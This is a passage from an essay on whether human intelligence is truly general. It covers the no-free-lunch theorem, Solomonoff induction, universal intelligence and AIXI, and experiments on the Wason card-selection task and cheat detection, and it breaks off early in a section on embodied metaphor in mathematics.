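An example shows how small this fraction is. Suppose a picture consists of 100 squares, each black or white. There are 2<sup>100</sup> such pictures, or about 10<sup>30</sup>. A rule that sorts them into two groups has to give an answer for every picture, and almost all such rules can't be stated much more briefly than by listing all 10<sup>30</sup> answers. The brain has roughly 10<sup>14</sup> or 10<sup>15</sup> connections between nerve cells, so almost none of these rules would fit in it.

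But they would not fit in all the world's computers either. The argument proves that humans are not universal, but it proves the same about octopuses, chess programs and any superintelligence, so it gives no reason to think that humans are narrower than other possible minds. A similar exchange took place in 2014 under the forum post *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, which described humans as far from general because they would be hopeless at predicting what a complicated, randomly chosen program would do. A commenter replied that nothing with limited computing power could predict this.

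The chess example is better evidence because it compares people with something that beats them, but it concerns only one task. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues against ranking all minds on a single scale, and infers that an AI system's failure at a seemingly obvious task does not by itself show that it lacks general intelligence. The same should hold for people who lose to computers, since Carlsen, unlike the program that beats him, can do much more than play chess.

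### The no-free-lunch theorem

David Wolpert and William Macready proved the best-known version of the theorem in 1997. They showed that, averaged over all possible problems with each counting equally, every method of searching for the best solution does as well as picking solutions at random. A similar theorem covers learning. If every possible pattern in the data is equally likely, no rule for predicting new data beats any other on average.

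A small example shows why. There are eight strings of three bits, and the task is to predict the third bit of a string from the first two. One possible rule is to predict that the third bit will match the second.

| First two bits | Possible strings | Prediction | Correct for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 000, 001 | 0 | 000 |
| 01 | 010, 011 | 1 | 011 |
| 10 | 100, 101 | 0 | 100 |
| 11 | 110, 111 | 1 | 111 |

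The rule is right for four of the eight strings. Any other rule would also be right for four, because each pair of opening bits is followed by 0 in one string and by 1 in another. If all eight strings are equally likely, every rule is right half the time.

Now suppose that 000 and 111 each have a probability of 0.3 and the other six strings share the remaining 0.4 equally. The rule "repeat the last bit" is right for 000 and 111, which have a combined probability of 0.6, and for 011 and 100, which add about 0.13. It is therefore right about 73 per cent of the time, and no rule does better. The opposite rule, "switch to the other bit", is right only about 27 per cent of the time.

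A learner can therefore beat chance only if some patterns are more common than others and its assumptions, called its inductive bias, favour the common ones. The theorem rules out a learner that succeeds without such assumptions, but it leaves open how wide a range of real problems one set of assumptions might cover.

Goldfeder and colleagues use the theorem to reject any definition of AGI that covers every computable task. They also argue that if a system divided a finite amount of energy among infinitely many tasks, the amount for each would shrink to nothing, so a system that concentrated on a few tasks would outperform it. This argument would be decisive if every task had to be learned separately, but a child who learns to count can use the skill for money, music and football scores without relearning it each time.

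### Chollet's octopus and Yudkowsky's coins

The AI researcher François Chollet had used the theorem in 2017, in an essay arguing that AI could not set off an "intelligence explosion" by repeatedly improving itself. He wrote that there is no such thing as general intelligence, and that "the intelligence of an octopus is specialized in the problem of being an octopus", just as human intelligence is specialised in being human. The human brain has built-in expectations about hands that grab and eyes that sit on a moving head, and he doubted that a newborn's brain would survive more than a few days in an octopus's body at the bottom of the sea.

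Yudkowsky answered in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. He quoted the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who called the theorem trivial and thought that using it to draw conclusions about the limits of AI was a bad sign. Yudkowsky himself argued that one mind can be more general than another even if none is best at everything. He illustrated this with rules for predicting the flips of a coin that may be biased.

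The narrowest rule always gives heads a probability of 73 per cent. If the coin has that bias, no rule can predict it better, but this one cannot adjust to a coin with a different bias.

Laplace's rule of succession starts by treating every possible bias as equally likely. After M heads and N tails, the probability it gives to heads on the next flip is

(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

Before the first flip, the predicted probability of heads is one-half. After four heads and no tails, it is 5/6, which leaves 1/6 for tails. After 150 heads and 75 tails, it is 151/227, or about two-thirds.

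People are even more general than Laplace's rule. Someone who sees HTTHTTHTT can soon predict that the next flip will be heads, while the rule can only estimate the proportion of heads, which here is about a third.

We can calculate what a rule gains or loses by being more general using a standard score for predictions, which measures surprise in bits. If a rule gave the actual outcome a probability of one-half, the surprise is 1 bit. If it gave one-quarter, the surprise is 2 bits, and if it was certain and right, the surprise is 0 bits. The table gives the total surprise over 100 flips, and lower numbers are better.

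| Rule | 73 heads, 27 tails | 7 heads, 93 tails | 50 heads, 50 tails | HTT repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 73% for heads | 84 | 179 | 117 | 140 |
| Laplace's rule | 87 | 41 | 103 | 96 |
| Always 50% | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Laplace's rule does only 3 bits worse than the specialised rule on the coin that rule is ideal for, and 138 bits better on the coin that seldom lands heads. On a fair coin, where there is nothing to learn, it does only 3 bits worse than always guessing 50 per cent. A person who guessed at 50 per cent for the first twelve flips of a repeating HTT sequence, then noticed the pattern and was 99 per cent sure of each later flip, would finish with a loss of about 13 bits.

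In this example, generality reduces accuracy only slightly. It may have larger drawbacks in other ways, since looking for patterns takes more memory and computing than counting heads and tails. The example also doesn't show how many kinds of pattern people can find. A short program can print the binary digits of pi, but almost anyone who saw those digits as a series of heads and tails would think they were random. LeCun is right that people miss some patterns, including some very simple ones.

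Yudkowsky also used the coins to answer the octopus argument. The part of the brain that controls movement might be like the fixed rule, unable to learn to control any other body. Or it might be like a version of Laplace's rule that starts as if 72 heads and 26 tails had already been observed. That version also starts with a 73 per cent probability of heads, but after a thousand flips of a coin that lands heads 7 per cent of the time, its estimate would fall to about 13 per cent. A newborn could have either mechanism, and at first nobody could tell which. The innate expectations that psychologists find in infants are therefore weak evidence about what adults can learn.

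Yudkowsky also thought that a human could probably learn to control an octopus-like robot from a console, because people have learned to drive cars and fly aircraft. People can function on the Moon, where no ancestor ever lived, because past experience is still a guide to the future there, as it is on Earth. In a universe where it was not, people would fail completely. Yudkowsky agreed with Chollet that human intelligence suits a particular class of problem, but he thought the class was very broad.

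### Solomonoff induction and the structure of real data

The most general rule on Yudkowsky's list is Solomonoff induction, which the mathematician Ray Solomonoff devised in the 1960s. It uses every computer program that could have produced the data so far. Each program gets a weight that halves with every extra bit of its length, so a program ten bits longer than another has about a thousandth of the weight. It then predicts the next item by a weighted vote of these programs.

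The procedure can learn any pattern that a program can generate. If a 200-bit program produces the data, the total surprise will never be more than 200 bits above that of someone who knew the program from the start, even after a billion flips. Very short programs can generate HTT repeated or the digits of pi. But no real machine could carry out the procedure, because there are infinitely many programs to try and no general way to tell which of them will ever produce an answer.

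Solomonoff induction has an inductive bias too, because it assumes that simple patterns are more likely than complicated ones. Whether that assumption is useful depends on the world. Most possible data have no simple pattern. Fewer than one in a thousand strings of a given length have a description more than ten bits shorter than the string itself, because there are too few short descriptions.

In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning*, however, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue that real-world problems tend to have simple structure and that neural networks are biased towards simplicity. They rearranged tables of data unrelated to images into the form of images, then trained image-recognition networks on them. The networks still found enough structure to compress the data. The researchers also found that language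 models favour simple sequences over complex ones, even before training, when the connections inside the model are still random.

This weakens the argument from the no-free-lunch theorem that each kind of problem needs its own kind of learner. If pictures, medical records and flight delays all contain simple patterns, a single learner that looks for such patterns can do well on all of them. A brain could have a general-purpose mechanism for the same reason. Evolution may still have supplied many specialised mechanisms because they were faster or needed less energy, and experiments on artificial networks cannot settle whether it did.

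LeCun could object that people chose the data. Researchers record things that they can measure and already suspect have a pattern, so their datasets may include only the kinds of problems that humans can imagine. The objection has some force, but people did not choose the laws of physics, which can be stated in short mathematical form and hold in distant galaxies as well as on Earth.

### Universal intelligence

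Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter extended Solomonoff's idea from prediction to action in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They define intelligence informally as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and then turn this into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, and μ is an environment that a computer program could simulate. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to earn in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment. The agent's universal intelligence, Υ, is the sum of its expected rewards over all such environments, each multiplied by a weight. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of about a thousandth, and one with a 20-bit program has a weight of about a millionth.

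Hassabis accused LeCun of confusing this notion with general intelligence. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people have neither kind, and they reject Legg and Hutter's definition as a goal for AI because no finite system could perform strongly across so many environments. No finite system could get the highest possible score, but a measure can still be useful if nothing reaches the top of its scale. The argument about dividing energy among infinitely many tasks is also weaker here than it looks, because the weights add up to no more than 1, so a finite, though perhaps enormous, number of environments accounts for 99 per cent of the total weight.

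A more serious difficulty is that the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. The value of K therefore depends on the choice of reference machine, which is in effect a programming language. Suppose environment A has a 1-bit program on one machine and environment B has a 10-bit program on the same machine. An agent that earns full reward in A and nothing in B gets 0.5 from the two, and an agent that does the reverse gets about 0.001. On a machine where the program lengths are swapped, the scores are swapped too.

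Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that the effect can be extreme. They studied AIXI, Hutter's design for an ideal agent, which weights environments as Solomonoff induction does and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. On a suitable reference machine, the simplest environments are ones in which any departure from some fixed routine leads to zero reward forever. As long as the routine earns a little reward, an AIXI based on that machine will follow it indefinitely, because it expects almost no reward if it tries anything else. It therefore never learns that departing from the routine would not end its rewards.

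They showed that any behaviour a computer could carry out scores close to the highest possible on this measure for some choice of reference machine. For some other choices, an AIXI built for a different reference machine scores close to the lowest possible.

A bad reference machine harms a pure predictor much less than it harms an agent. It adds a fixed number of bits to the predictor's total surprise, but the predictor eventually recovers because the data keep arriving whatever it expects. An agent's actions determine what it observes, so a false assumption can keep the agent from ever gathering the evidence that would correct it.

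Leike and Hutter's result means that mathematics alone cannot establish whether humans score high or low, because someone has to decide which environments count as simple. If we chose a reference machine on which the regularities of our world have short programs, humans would probably look much more general. That choice seems sensible for measuring how well a mind would do in our universe, but it builds an assumption about the universe into the measure.

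### What Turing universality gives a brain

In 1936, Turing modelled his machine on a clerk who calculates with pencil and paper, following fixed rules. He proved that one such machine, now called a universal Turing machine, can imitate any other when given a description of that machine. Any programmable computer can do the same within the limits of its memory.

In principle, a person with enough time, patience and paper can carry out any computation that a machine can. Someone who knew no chess strategy could follow the instructions of the best chess program by hand and beat Carlsen. If the program needed a billion elementary steps to choose a move, and the person did one a second without sleeping, each move would take about 32 years, so the method would be useless in a timed game.

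Hassabis makes the stronger claim that the brain could *learn* anything computable. This does not follow from Turing's result, which guarantees only that a universal machine can carry out a program someone gives it, not that it can find the program for itself. A universal machine can run a very narrow learner. For example, an ordinary laptop is universal apart from its limited memory, but if it only applies Laplace's rule, it will never discover the pattern in HTTHTT.

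Taken literally, the stronger claim is false for any learner that is itself a computer program. One can write a second program that runs the learner and outputs the opposite of each prediction, so that if the learner predicts heads, the next item is tails. The resulting series is computable, and the learner gets every item wrong, however much time, memory and data it has. Solomonoff induction is exempt only because no program can carry it out. If the brain is a computing device, as Hassabis assumes, the argument applies to people as well.

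This only slightly weakens the case for human generality, because nature rarely contains a mechanism that predicts a person's guesses and does the opposite. But Hassabis's examples of science and the 747 support his case better than Turing machines do. Those examples are evidence that human learning reaches far beyond hunting and gathering, even if it has limits.

### Measuring how a mind learns

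In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet proposed defining intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills over some range of tasks. The definition accounts for how much the system already knew, how much experience it needed, and how much the new situations differed from those it had already met. He argued that skill alone is a poor guide to intelligence because a developer can produce almost any level of skill by building in enough knowledge or supplying enough training data. A program might play Go better than any human after millions of practice games and still be a less efficient learner than a child who plays passably after fifty.

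If Anyone Builds It illustrates a similar idea with two newcomers to a town. Alice memorises the routes to the shops and her office, while Beth studies a map. Alice may be quicker on her usual routes, but Beth can find her way anywhere, avoid traffic, or even plan the streets of another town. A test of their journeys to work would not show this difference. According to the article, however, nobody yet has a mature formal theory of what makes one kind of learning more general than another.

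Chollet's measure requires an estimate of what the learner knew at the start, which evolutionary psychologists dispute in the case of humans. If a child needs only fifty games because evolution has already supplied ideas about space, rivals and goals, her efficiency is partly inherited. Chollet's answer was to compare people and machines on tasks that draw only on a few kinds of knowledge that humans are thought to have from birth or acquire very early, such as ideas about objects, agents, numbers and basic geometry. He built the first of the ARC-AGI tests on this principle. He still called human intelligence general, but only "in a limited sense".

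Goldfeder and colleagues find that phrase contradictory and want to drop the word "general". They propose "superhuman adaptable intelligence" instead, which could learn to outdo people at any task people can do, and could also learn useful tasks that people cannot do. They would measure it by how quickly it learns. LeCun similarly says in The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* that intelligence lies in solving new problems without prior training.

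A system that met their definition would be general by most people's standards, so their disagreement with Hassabis is partly about what "general" means. They also leave "useful" undefined, and a speed of learning means little until someone decides which tasks to include. Their proposal therefore has much the same problem as the choice of a reference machine.

Their more substantive claim is that one system that does everything will be worse at each task than a set of specialists. They point to AlphaFold, a DeepMind system that made great progress in predicting the shapes of proteins because its designers built it for that purpose. They predict that an AI trained both to predict protein shapes and to fold laundry would not match it. They also cite evidence that when one network learns several tasks, training on one can damage performance on another. They allow for an exception if the system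 divides itself into specialised parts and sends each problem to the right one. Some large AI models already work roughly like this, and such a system would still be general when viewed from the outside.

*The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* gives a toy example of how a specialized mind could be more powerful than a general one. It rates minds from 0 to 100 on social, spatial and scientific intelligence, and assumes that a mind's power is the product of the three scores. A mind with scores of 10, 10 and 10 has a power of 1,000, and one with 100, 5 and 5 has a power of 2,500. If both take the same effort to build, the specialist is the better choice. But if the same effort could produce a generalist with scores of 15, 15 and 15, the generalist would be better, with a power of 3,375. Which is better depends on how much effort each kind of ability takes, and that can't be worked out from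 a theorem.

One commenter on the post suggested that a general intelligence might consist mainly of a mechanism for acquiring skills, which builds a specialised mechanism for each new subject. The commenter guessed that people can learn a subject only if they can map it onto a form of thought that comes naturally to them. Someone with a few extra natural forms of thought might then seem superintelligent, because they could solve hard problems in ways nobody else had thought of.

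## Experiments on the card-selection task

If people reason with a single general ability, a logical problem should presumably be about equally hard whatever its subject. In the 1960s, the psychologist Peter Wason devised a puzzle that became the standard way to test this. In one version, four cards each have a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the sides facing up show A, K, 2 and 7. The rule is that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. The task is to choose the cards one must turn over to find out whether the rule is true.

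The answer is A and 7. Only a vowel paired with an odd number breaks the rule, so the A breaks it if the other side is odd, and the 7 breaks it if the other side is a vowel. The 2 cannot break it, because the rule allows consonants to have even numbers too. Psychologists write such rules as "if P, then Q". Here P is a vowel and Q is an even number, so the correct cards are P and not-Q.

Philip Johnson-Laird and Wason reported in 1970 that only 4 per cent of people chose these two cards, while 46 per cent chose the A and the 2, and 33 per cent chose the A alone. *The Wason Selection Task* (Ragni, Kola and Johnson-Laird, 2017) pooled hundreds of later experiments and found the same tendency to overlook a card that could prove the rule false.

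The puzzle becomes much easier when the rule is about under-age drinking. In 1982, according to Nautilus, the psychologists Richard Griggs and James Cox asked people to imagine they were police officers in a bar, enforcing the rule that anyone drinking beer must be over 21. Three-quarters solved the problem. If the cards show a beer, a cola, a 25-year-old and a 16-year-old, the officer has to check the beer drinker's age and the 16-year-old's drink, which are again the P and not-Q cards. Language Log's *The Wason selection test* describes classroom demonstrations in which every student got a version of this problem right.

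Familiarity alone does not explain the difference. Cosmides and Tooby point out in *Reasoning and Natural Selection* that fewer than half of people usually solve the puzzle even with everyday rules such as "If a person goes to Boston, then he takes the subway."

### The cheat-detection hypothesis

Cosmides proposed in the 1980s that the drinking rule is easy because people treat it as a kind of bargain, in which someone may have a benefit only if they meet a requirement. *Adaptations for Reasoning About Social Exchange* (Cosmides and Tooby, 2015) quotes Nisa, a !Kung woman, who says she won't share food with people who never give her anything. Mathematical models of evolution suggest that an animal that helps others in return for help will lose out unless it can recognise those who take without giving and stop helping them.

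Cosmides inferred that natural selection had probably given people a mechanism for detecting cheats, one of the many specialized mechanisms that massive modularity predicts. It would look for anyone who took the benefit without meeting the requirement, rather than apply logic to the cards. In the drinking problem, this search happens to lead to the logically correct cards.

She and her colleagues tested this with rules for which cheat detection and logic give different answers. One such rule is "If you give me a basket of fish, then you may use my motorboat." This rule is "switched" because the requirement comes before the benefit. A cheat is someone who used the boat (Q) without giving any fish (not-P). Textbook logic instead requires checking the person who gave fish (P) and the person who did not use the boat (not-Q), neither of whom can be a cheat. Most people choose the cards that would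 expose a cheat.

This is good evidence that they are not applying textbook logic, but weaker evidence for a special mechanism. Anyone who understands the offer will take it to mean that you may use the boat *only* if you give fish, and on that reading the person who used the boat without giving any has broken the rule. A general ability to understand what people mean would lead to the same choice.

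Unfamiliar bargains are a better test of whether people have simply learned particular rules. Cosmides, Barrett and Tooby (2010), in *Adaptive Specializations, Social Exchange, and the Evolution of Human Intelligence*, report that people do as well with "if you get a tattoo on your face, then I'll give you cassava root" as with bargains they know. They also cite evidence that children can detect cheats by age three or four. But even a three-year-old has had some practice with bargains and could apply a general idea of a bargain to a new case.

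Precautions are harder for the hypothesis to explain, because someone who ignores a precaution isn't cheating anyone. Yet between 65 and 80 per cent of people solve the puzzle when the rule is something like "If you work with toxic gases, then you must wear a gas mask", about the same as for bargains. One explanation is that people have a general ability to reason about what others may or must do. Cosmides and her colleagues propose a second special-purpose mechanism instead, for avoiding hazards. To test this, they needed someone who had lost the ability to reason about one kind of rule but not the other.

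### The patient R.M.

In 1974 a 25-year-old man known as R.M. had a bicycle accident that damaged his orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, and the front of both temporal lobes. The damage also cut off much of the input to his amygdalae, which play a part in emotion. His IQ scores remained close to average, at 92 for verbal tasks and 102 for non-verbal ones. His family said he did not realise when people were taking advantage of him.

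In *Selective impairment of reasoning about social exchange in a patient with bilateral limbic system damage*, Stone, Cosmides and colleagues (2002) gave the patient 18 card-selection problems about bargains and 23 about precautions. Thirty-seven people without brain damage had found the two kinds equally hard. The researchers also tested two other patients, R.B. and B.G., whose brain damage overlapped with his.

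| | Precautions correct | Bargains correct |
|---|---|---|
| R.M. | 70% | 39% |
| R.B. | 85% | 83% |
| B.G. | 100% | 100% |
| People without brain damage (average) | 71% | 70% |

R.M. did about as well on precautions as the average person without brain damage, but he solved only 7 of the 18 bargains. The gap between his two scores was about 2.6 standard deviations larger than the average gap in the comparison group. General damage to reasoning would not explain this, nor would the amount of tissue he had lost, since R.B. had lost more. The two kinds of problem were also closely matched in length, with bargains averaging 153.7 words and precautions 154.0, and R.M.'s errors did not tend to fall on the problems that other people found hardest.

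The result suggests that reasoning about bargains and reasoning about hazards rely on partly different mechanisms. It is less clear that R.M. had lost a mechanism for detecting cheats. He also had trouble recognising when someone had given offence by accident and picking out words for mental states, such as "think" and "imagine". R.B. and B.G. did much better on those tests. Recognising a cheat often requires working out what someone wants and intends, so a wider difficulty in understanding other minds could explain R.M.'s scores. Consistent with this explanation, Ermer, Guerin and colleagues (2006), in *Theory of mind broad and narrow*, found from brain recordings that reasoning about bargains engages areas involved in thinking about other people's mental states, while reasoning about precautions does not.

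R.M. is also only one patient. Stone and her colleagues wrote that a patient with the opposite pattern, good at bargains and bad at precautions, would considerably strengthen their case. Without such a patient, the bargains may have been harder for a damaged brain in some way that the matching missed. Even two separate mechanisms in an adult would not show that both had evolved. Brain damage can destroy the ability to read while sparing speech, yet writing is too recent for natural selection to have built a mechanism for reading.

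### The Shiwiar

If cheat detection evolved, people everywhere should have it. In *Cross-cultural evidence of cognitive adaptations for social exchange among the Shiwiar of Ecuadorian Amazonia*, Sugiyama, Tooby and Cosmides (2002) tested this with 21 people who lived by hunting, fishing and gardening, far from any road. The participants could not read, so the researchers replaced the words on the cards with photographs behind doors. Each participant saw one photograph at a time and said whether the other door needed opening.

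One rule was that anyone who eats mongongo nuts, described as an aphrodisiac, must have a chest tattoo, described as a sign of marriage. Another was the bargain about fish and a motorboat. The third, for comparison, was that a picture of a green butterfly must have a red flower below it.

For both bargains, 86 per cent of the Shiwiar checked the person who had taken the benefit, and 81 to 86 per cent checked the person who had not met the requirement. Harvard students had chosen the equivalent cards 75 to 92 per cent of the time.

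The Shiwiar also opened many doors that they did not need to. Only a third of them chose exactly the right two cards for the nut rule, compared with 48 per cent for the boat rule and 14 per cent for the butterfly rule. The butterfly figure is not reliably better than the 6 per cent expected from guessing. With so few participants, the difference between the nut rule and the butterfly rule just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The result for the boat rule was clearer, since nearly half the Shiwiar chose only the used-the-boat and gave-no-fish cards, and nobody chose the corresponding pair for the butterflies.

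Sugiyama and colleagues attribute the extra choices to the strangeness of the test, since ignoring interesting information would be odd outside a classroom. That is plausible, and the results rule out the idea that people learn to detect cheats from schooling or a market economy. But people could still learn it in other ways, because the Shiwiar trade favours too. Every known society has some form of exchange, so a child with a general ability to learn could pick up the idea of a cheat anywhere.

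### What makes people look for cheats

The 2010 experiments come closer to isolating the mechanism. Cosmides and colleagues compared rules that all require someone to do something before taking some action, but that differ in whether the action is a benefit. They gave each version to a separate group of 25 students. Some rules were about red rock and came with a story about a tribe's laws, and the others were set in Sears, a department store.

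| Rule | Correct |
|---|---|
| To go out at night, you must tie red rock round your ankle | 80% |
| To stay home at night, you must tie red rock round your ankle | 52% |
| To take out the rubbish, you must tie red rock round your ankle | 44% |
| The same rubbish rule, with the rock as protection from a hazard | 72% |
| A sale over $30 must have the manager's approval | 72% |
| A blue inventory form must have the manager's signature | 48% |
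| A blue inventory form must go in the metal bin | 32% |

If people were just good at applying rules about what is allowed, all seven rules should have been easy. Yet the share of students who solved the rule fell by 28 percentage points when "going out" was changed to "staying home", although the logic and the story stayed the same. The groups were small, however. The difference between the sales rule and the signature rule, for example, was significant only on a one-sided test, which assumes in advance which group will do better. The middle rows also pose some difficulty for the hypothesis. About half the students solved the rules about staying home and signing forms, which offer no obvious benefit. That is about twice the rate for abstract rules, so something other than cheat detection may have helped them.

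The next experiments kept the rule the same and changed only the story. The rule was that a student assigned to Dover High School, a very good school, must live in Dover City, where people pay high taxes to support it. Four volunteers had processed the documents, and participants had to choose which documents to check for violations. When the volunteers were mothers who might have cheated for their own children, 68 per cent of participants chose correctly. When they were angry volunteers who wanted to cause chaos, 45 per cent did. When they were absent-minded elderly ladies who might have made mistakes, 27 per cent did.

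A larger experiment, with about 350 people, separated three features of the story: whether the volunteers meant to break the rule, whether they would benefit, and whether they could easily do it. When all three were present, 64 per cent of participants answered correctly, compared with 46 per cent when two were present and 26 per cent when one or none was. Removing features made people worse at finding violations even when a violation would still give a child an undeserved place at a good school.

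This is the best evidence for cheat detection from the card task, because neither the rule nor the correct answer changed. A general mechanism could still explain part of the result. A story about scheming mothers directs attention to one kind of case, a child who lives outside Dover City but gets into Dover High. Absent-minded volunteers could make mistakes in either direction, such as sending a Dover City child to the worse school. That would not break the rule, but a participant looking for mistakes might check for it and choose too many cards.

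### Explanations from relevance and information

Sperber, Cara and Girotto (1995) argue in *Relevance Theory Explains the Selection Task* that people reason very little about the cards. In their account, people interpret the rule as they would any remark, think of whichever consequences come to mind most easily, and stop when the rule seems to have a point. They then choose the cards that bear on those consequences. A rule about drinking immediately brings to mind the under-age drinker, whereas a rule about vowels brings to mind only vowels and even numbers. The researchers predicted that a suitable story could make the task easy on any subject, and they reported four experiments in which people gave many correct answers even though the rules involved no bargain or hazard. The science writer Carl Zimmer notes that Sperber therefore doubts whether the task can support strong claims about human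 reasoning.

Relevance theory accounts well for the range of results, but it is hard to refute, since almost any change to a story can alter what seems relevant. It is also compatible with Cosmides's mechanism: if cheats come to mind more easily than other rule-breakers, an evolved sensitivity to cheating may be the reason.

Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater argued in 1994 that the usual "wrong" answer to the abstract puzzle is often sensible. In ordinary life, people test a rule to find out whether it holds generally, and the best evidence depends on how common the things it mentions are. Suppose you want to know whether a mushroom always causes headaches. One person in ten has eaten it, and one in ten would have a headache anyway. You think the mushroom is equally likely to always cause headaches or to have no effect. Information theory can measure how much you should expect to learn from each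 person, where 1 bit would settle the question.

| Whom you ask | Expected information |
|---|---|
| Someone who ate the mushroom (P) | 0.76 bits |
| Someone with a headache (Q) | 0.16 bits |
| Someone without a headache (not-Q) | 0.05 bits |
| Someone who did not eat the mushroom (not-P) | 0 bits |

Only the mushroom-eater and the person without a headache could prove the rule false. But most people without a headache have not eaten the mushroom, so asking one of them will usually tell you very little. Learning that the person with a headache ate it would be useful evidence. The two most informative choices are therefore P (the mushroom-eater) and Q (the person with a headache), the pair that 46 per cent of people chose in the early experiments.

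A bouncer, by contrast, already knows the law and wants to catch people breaking it, so only the beer drinker and the 16-year-old are worth checking. A single general-purpose mechanism that selects cards by their potential benefit would therefore produce both sets of answers. Cosmides and colleagues reply that in the school experiments every violation cost the taxpayers money, yet people still overlooked the accidental ones. This counts against a theory in which only the harm from a violation matters, but it is a weaker objection if people also consider how likely a violation is, because removing the intention or the ability to cheat makes violations rarer.

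A related objection is that the abstract and social versions pose different logical problems. In Wason's puzzle, participants decide whether a statement is true, whereas in the bar version they look for people breaking a law, which remains in force however many break it. Fodor argued in 2000 that the bouncer does not test a conditional statement at all, since the law places a requirement on beer drinkers and he only has to check whether they meet it. This criticism of the original comparison between vowels and beer is sound, but it explains the later results less well, because every participant in the school experiments had the same law to enforce. Cosmides and Tooby also used an abstract version in which a clerk has to find documents that break a filing rule, and fewer than a quarter of people solved it.

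The supplement to *On selecting evidence to test hypotheses*, a later analysis of the task, lists sixteen theories of what people are doing. Ragni and his colleagues tried to narrow the list by showing that people's choices of cards depend on one another, which would rule out any theory that treats each card separately. They concluded that a version of Johnson-Laird and Wason's 1970 theory fits best. In a critique on the page *Ragni and Johnson-Laird ask* (2020), David Kellen and Karl Christoph Klauer object that this version often fails to fit the data and that researchers are still far from eliminating most of the theories.

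### Language models and familiar content

A content effect is a difference in performance between problems that have the same logical form but are about different things. In *Language Models Show Human-Like Content Effects on Reasoning* (2022), Dasgupta, Lampinen and colleagues gave large language models new versions of the card task and found this effect. Like people, the models did better when the rule was realistic, such as that clients who go skydiving must have a parachute, than when it was arbitrary or contained nonsense words.

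The models are now several generations old, so their scores do not show what AI can do today. But even one such system is enough to show that a content effect does not by itself imply an evolved mechanism. These models began with a general method for learning to predict text, and their content effect came from training, not from natural selection for avoiding hazards or detecting cheats. A general-purpose learner therefore need not reason equally well about everything, and can do best on the kinds of problem it has met most often.

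Evolutionary psychologists can answer that the models may have copied the effect from human writing, which reflects whatever people find easy to think about. The experiment doesn't rule this out. It also compared realistic rules with unrealistic ones, a much cruder contrast than those in Cosmides's work. A more informative test would be to give a model the Dover High stories and see whether its accuracy also falls when the volunteers are merely absent-minded. If it did, then a system without the evolved mechanism can produce even the detailed pattern, although the model might still have absorbed it from people.

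### Reasoning as a tool for argument

Sperber later developed a different evolutionary account with the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier. In *Why Do Humans Reason?* (2011), they argue that reasoning evolved so that people could persuade others with arguments and judge the arguments others gave them, rather than to help individuals reach better conclusions on their own. They use "reasoning" narrowly, to mean finding and assessing reasons, and think that most other inference is intuitive.

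On this theory, people should be biased and rather lazy when they produce arguments, because speakers want to support their own side and can wait to see whether anyone objects. They should be more careful when they assess other people's arguments, because they will be misled if they accept bad ones. Someone alone with Wason's cards makes an intuitive choice and then finds reasons for it. In a group, someone who chose the 2 has to defend that choice to someone who didn't.

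David Moshman and Molly Geil (1998) had already found the sort of result that the theory predicts. In *Collaborative Reasoning*, they gave college students an abstract version of the card task. Only 9 per cent of those who worked alone solved it, compared with 75 per cent of the groups of five or six (15 out of 20). If each person has a 9 per cent chance of solving the task, about 38 per cent of groups of five and 43 per cent of groups of six should include someone who can solve it alone. That would account for only about 8 of the 15 successes, so discussion must have helped some groups find an answer that none of their members would have found alone.

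Trouche, Johansson, Hall and Mercier (2016) tested the other half of the theory in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*. Participants solved problems and gave reasons for their answers. The researchers later showed them one of their own arguments as if it came from someone else. More than half of those who did not notice the trick rejected the argument, and they were more likely to reject it if it was bad.

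These experiments are good evidence that people reason better when they argue, but they do not show why reasoning evolved. Groups have more ideas and catch more errors, so they would do better on a problem with a provable answer whatever reasoning evolved for. A person who plans a hunt or works out why a trap failed also benefits from sound reasoning without persuading anybody. Mercier and Sperber reply that solitary reasoning usually just strengthens what people already believe, which would be a strange defect in a tool for private use. That is a fair point about bias, but evolved tools often have defects. Group discussion doesn't always help, since groups whose members already agree tend to become more extreme. Mercier and Sperber think this happens because nobody argues the other side.

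If they are right, reasoning serves a special purpose but applies to a very wide range of subjects, since people can argue about anything from a stolen goat to a theorem. It would also be connected with truth only indirectly. A speaker gains by winning the argument whether or not the conclusion is true, and true conclusions are easier to defend mainly because listeners resist bad arguments.

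## Experiments and brain recordings on space and balance in abstract thought

Cosmides and Tooby looked for mechanisms that evolved for reasoning about particular subjects, such as bargains and hazards. Lakoff and Johnson propose a less direct link between evolution and thought, in which people reason about justice or arithmetic with patterns they first learned by moving their bodies.

Their central idea is the conceptual metaphor, which maps something concrete and familiar onto something abstract, so that conclusions about the one carry over to the other. Johnson applied this idea to balance in *The Body in the Mind* (1987). Children learn to balance by wobbling and falling, not by following rules. They learn a pattern in which forces on either side of a point cancel out, and Johnson thinks adults use the same pattern to understand fairness and proof. For example, a judge weighs the evidence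 on both sides, and her sentence should restore a balance that the crime upset. Johnson also says that balance has the properties mathematicians require of equality, such as that two weights that each balance a third will balance each other.

### Metaphor in mathematics

Lakoff and the cognitive scientist Rafael Núñez extended the theory in *Where Mathematics Comes From* (2000). As Winter and Yoshimi (2020) explain in *Metaphor and the Philosophical Implications of Embodied Mathematics*, the book traces arithmetic to four bodily activities. People can think of addition as putting objects on a pile, building an object out of parts, lengthening a measuring stick, or walking along a path.

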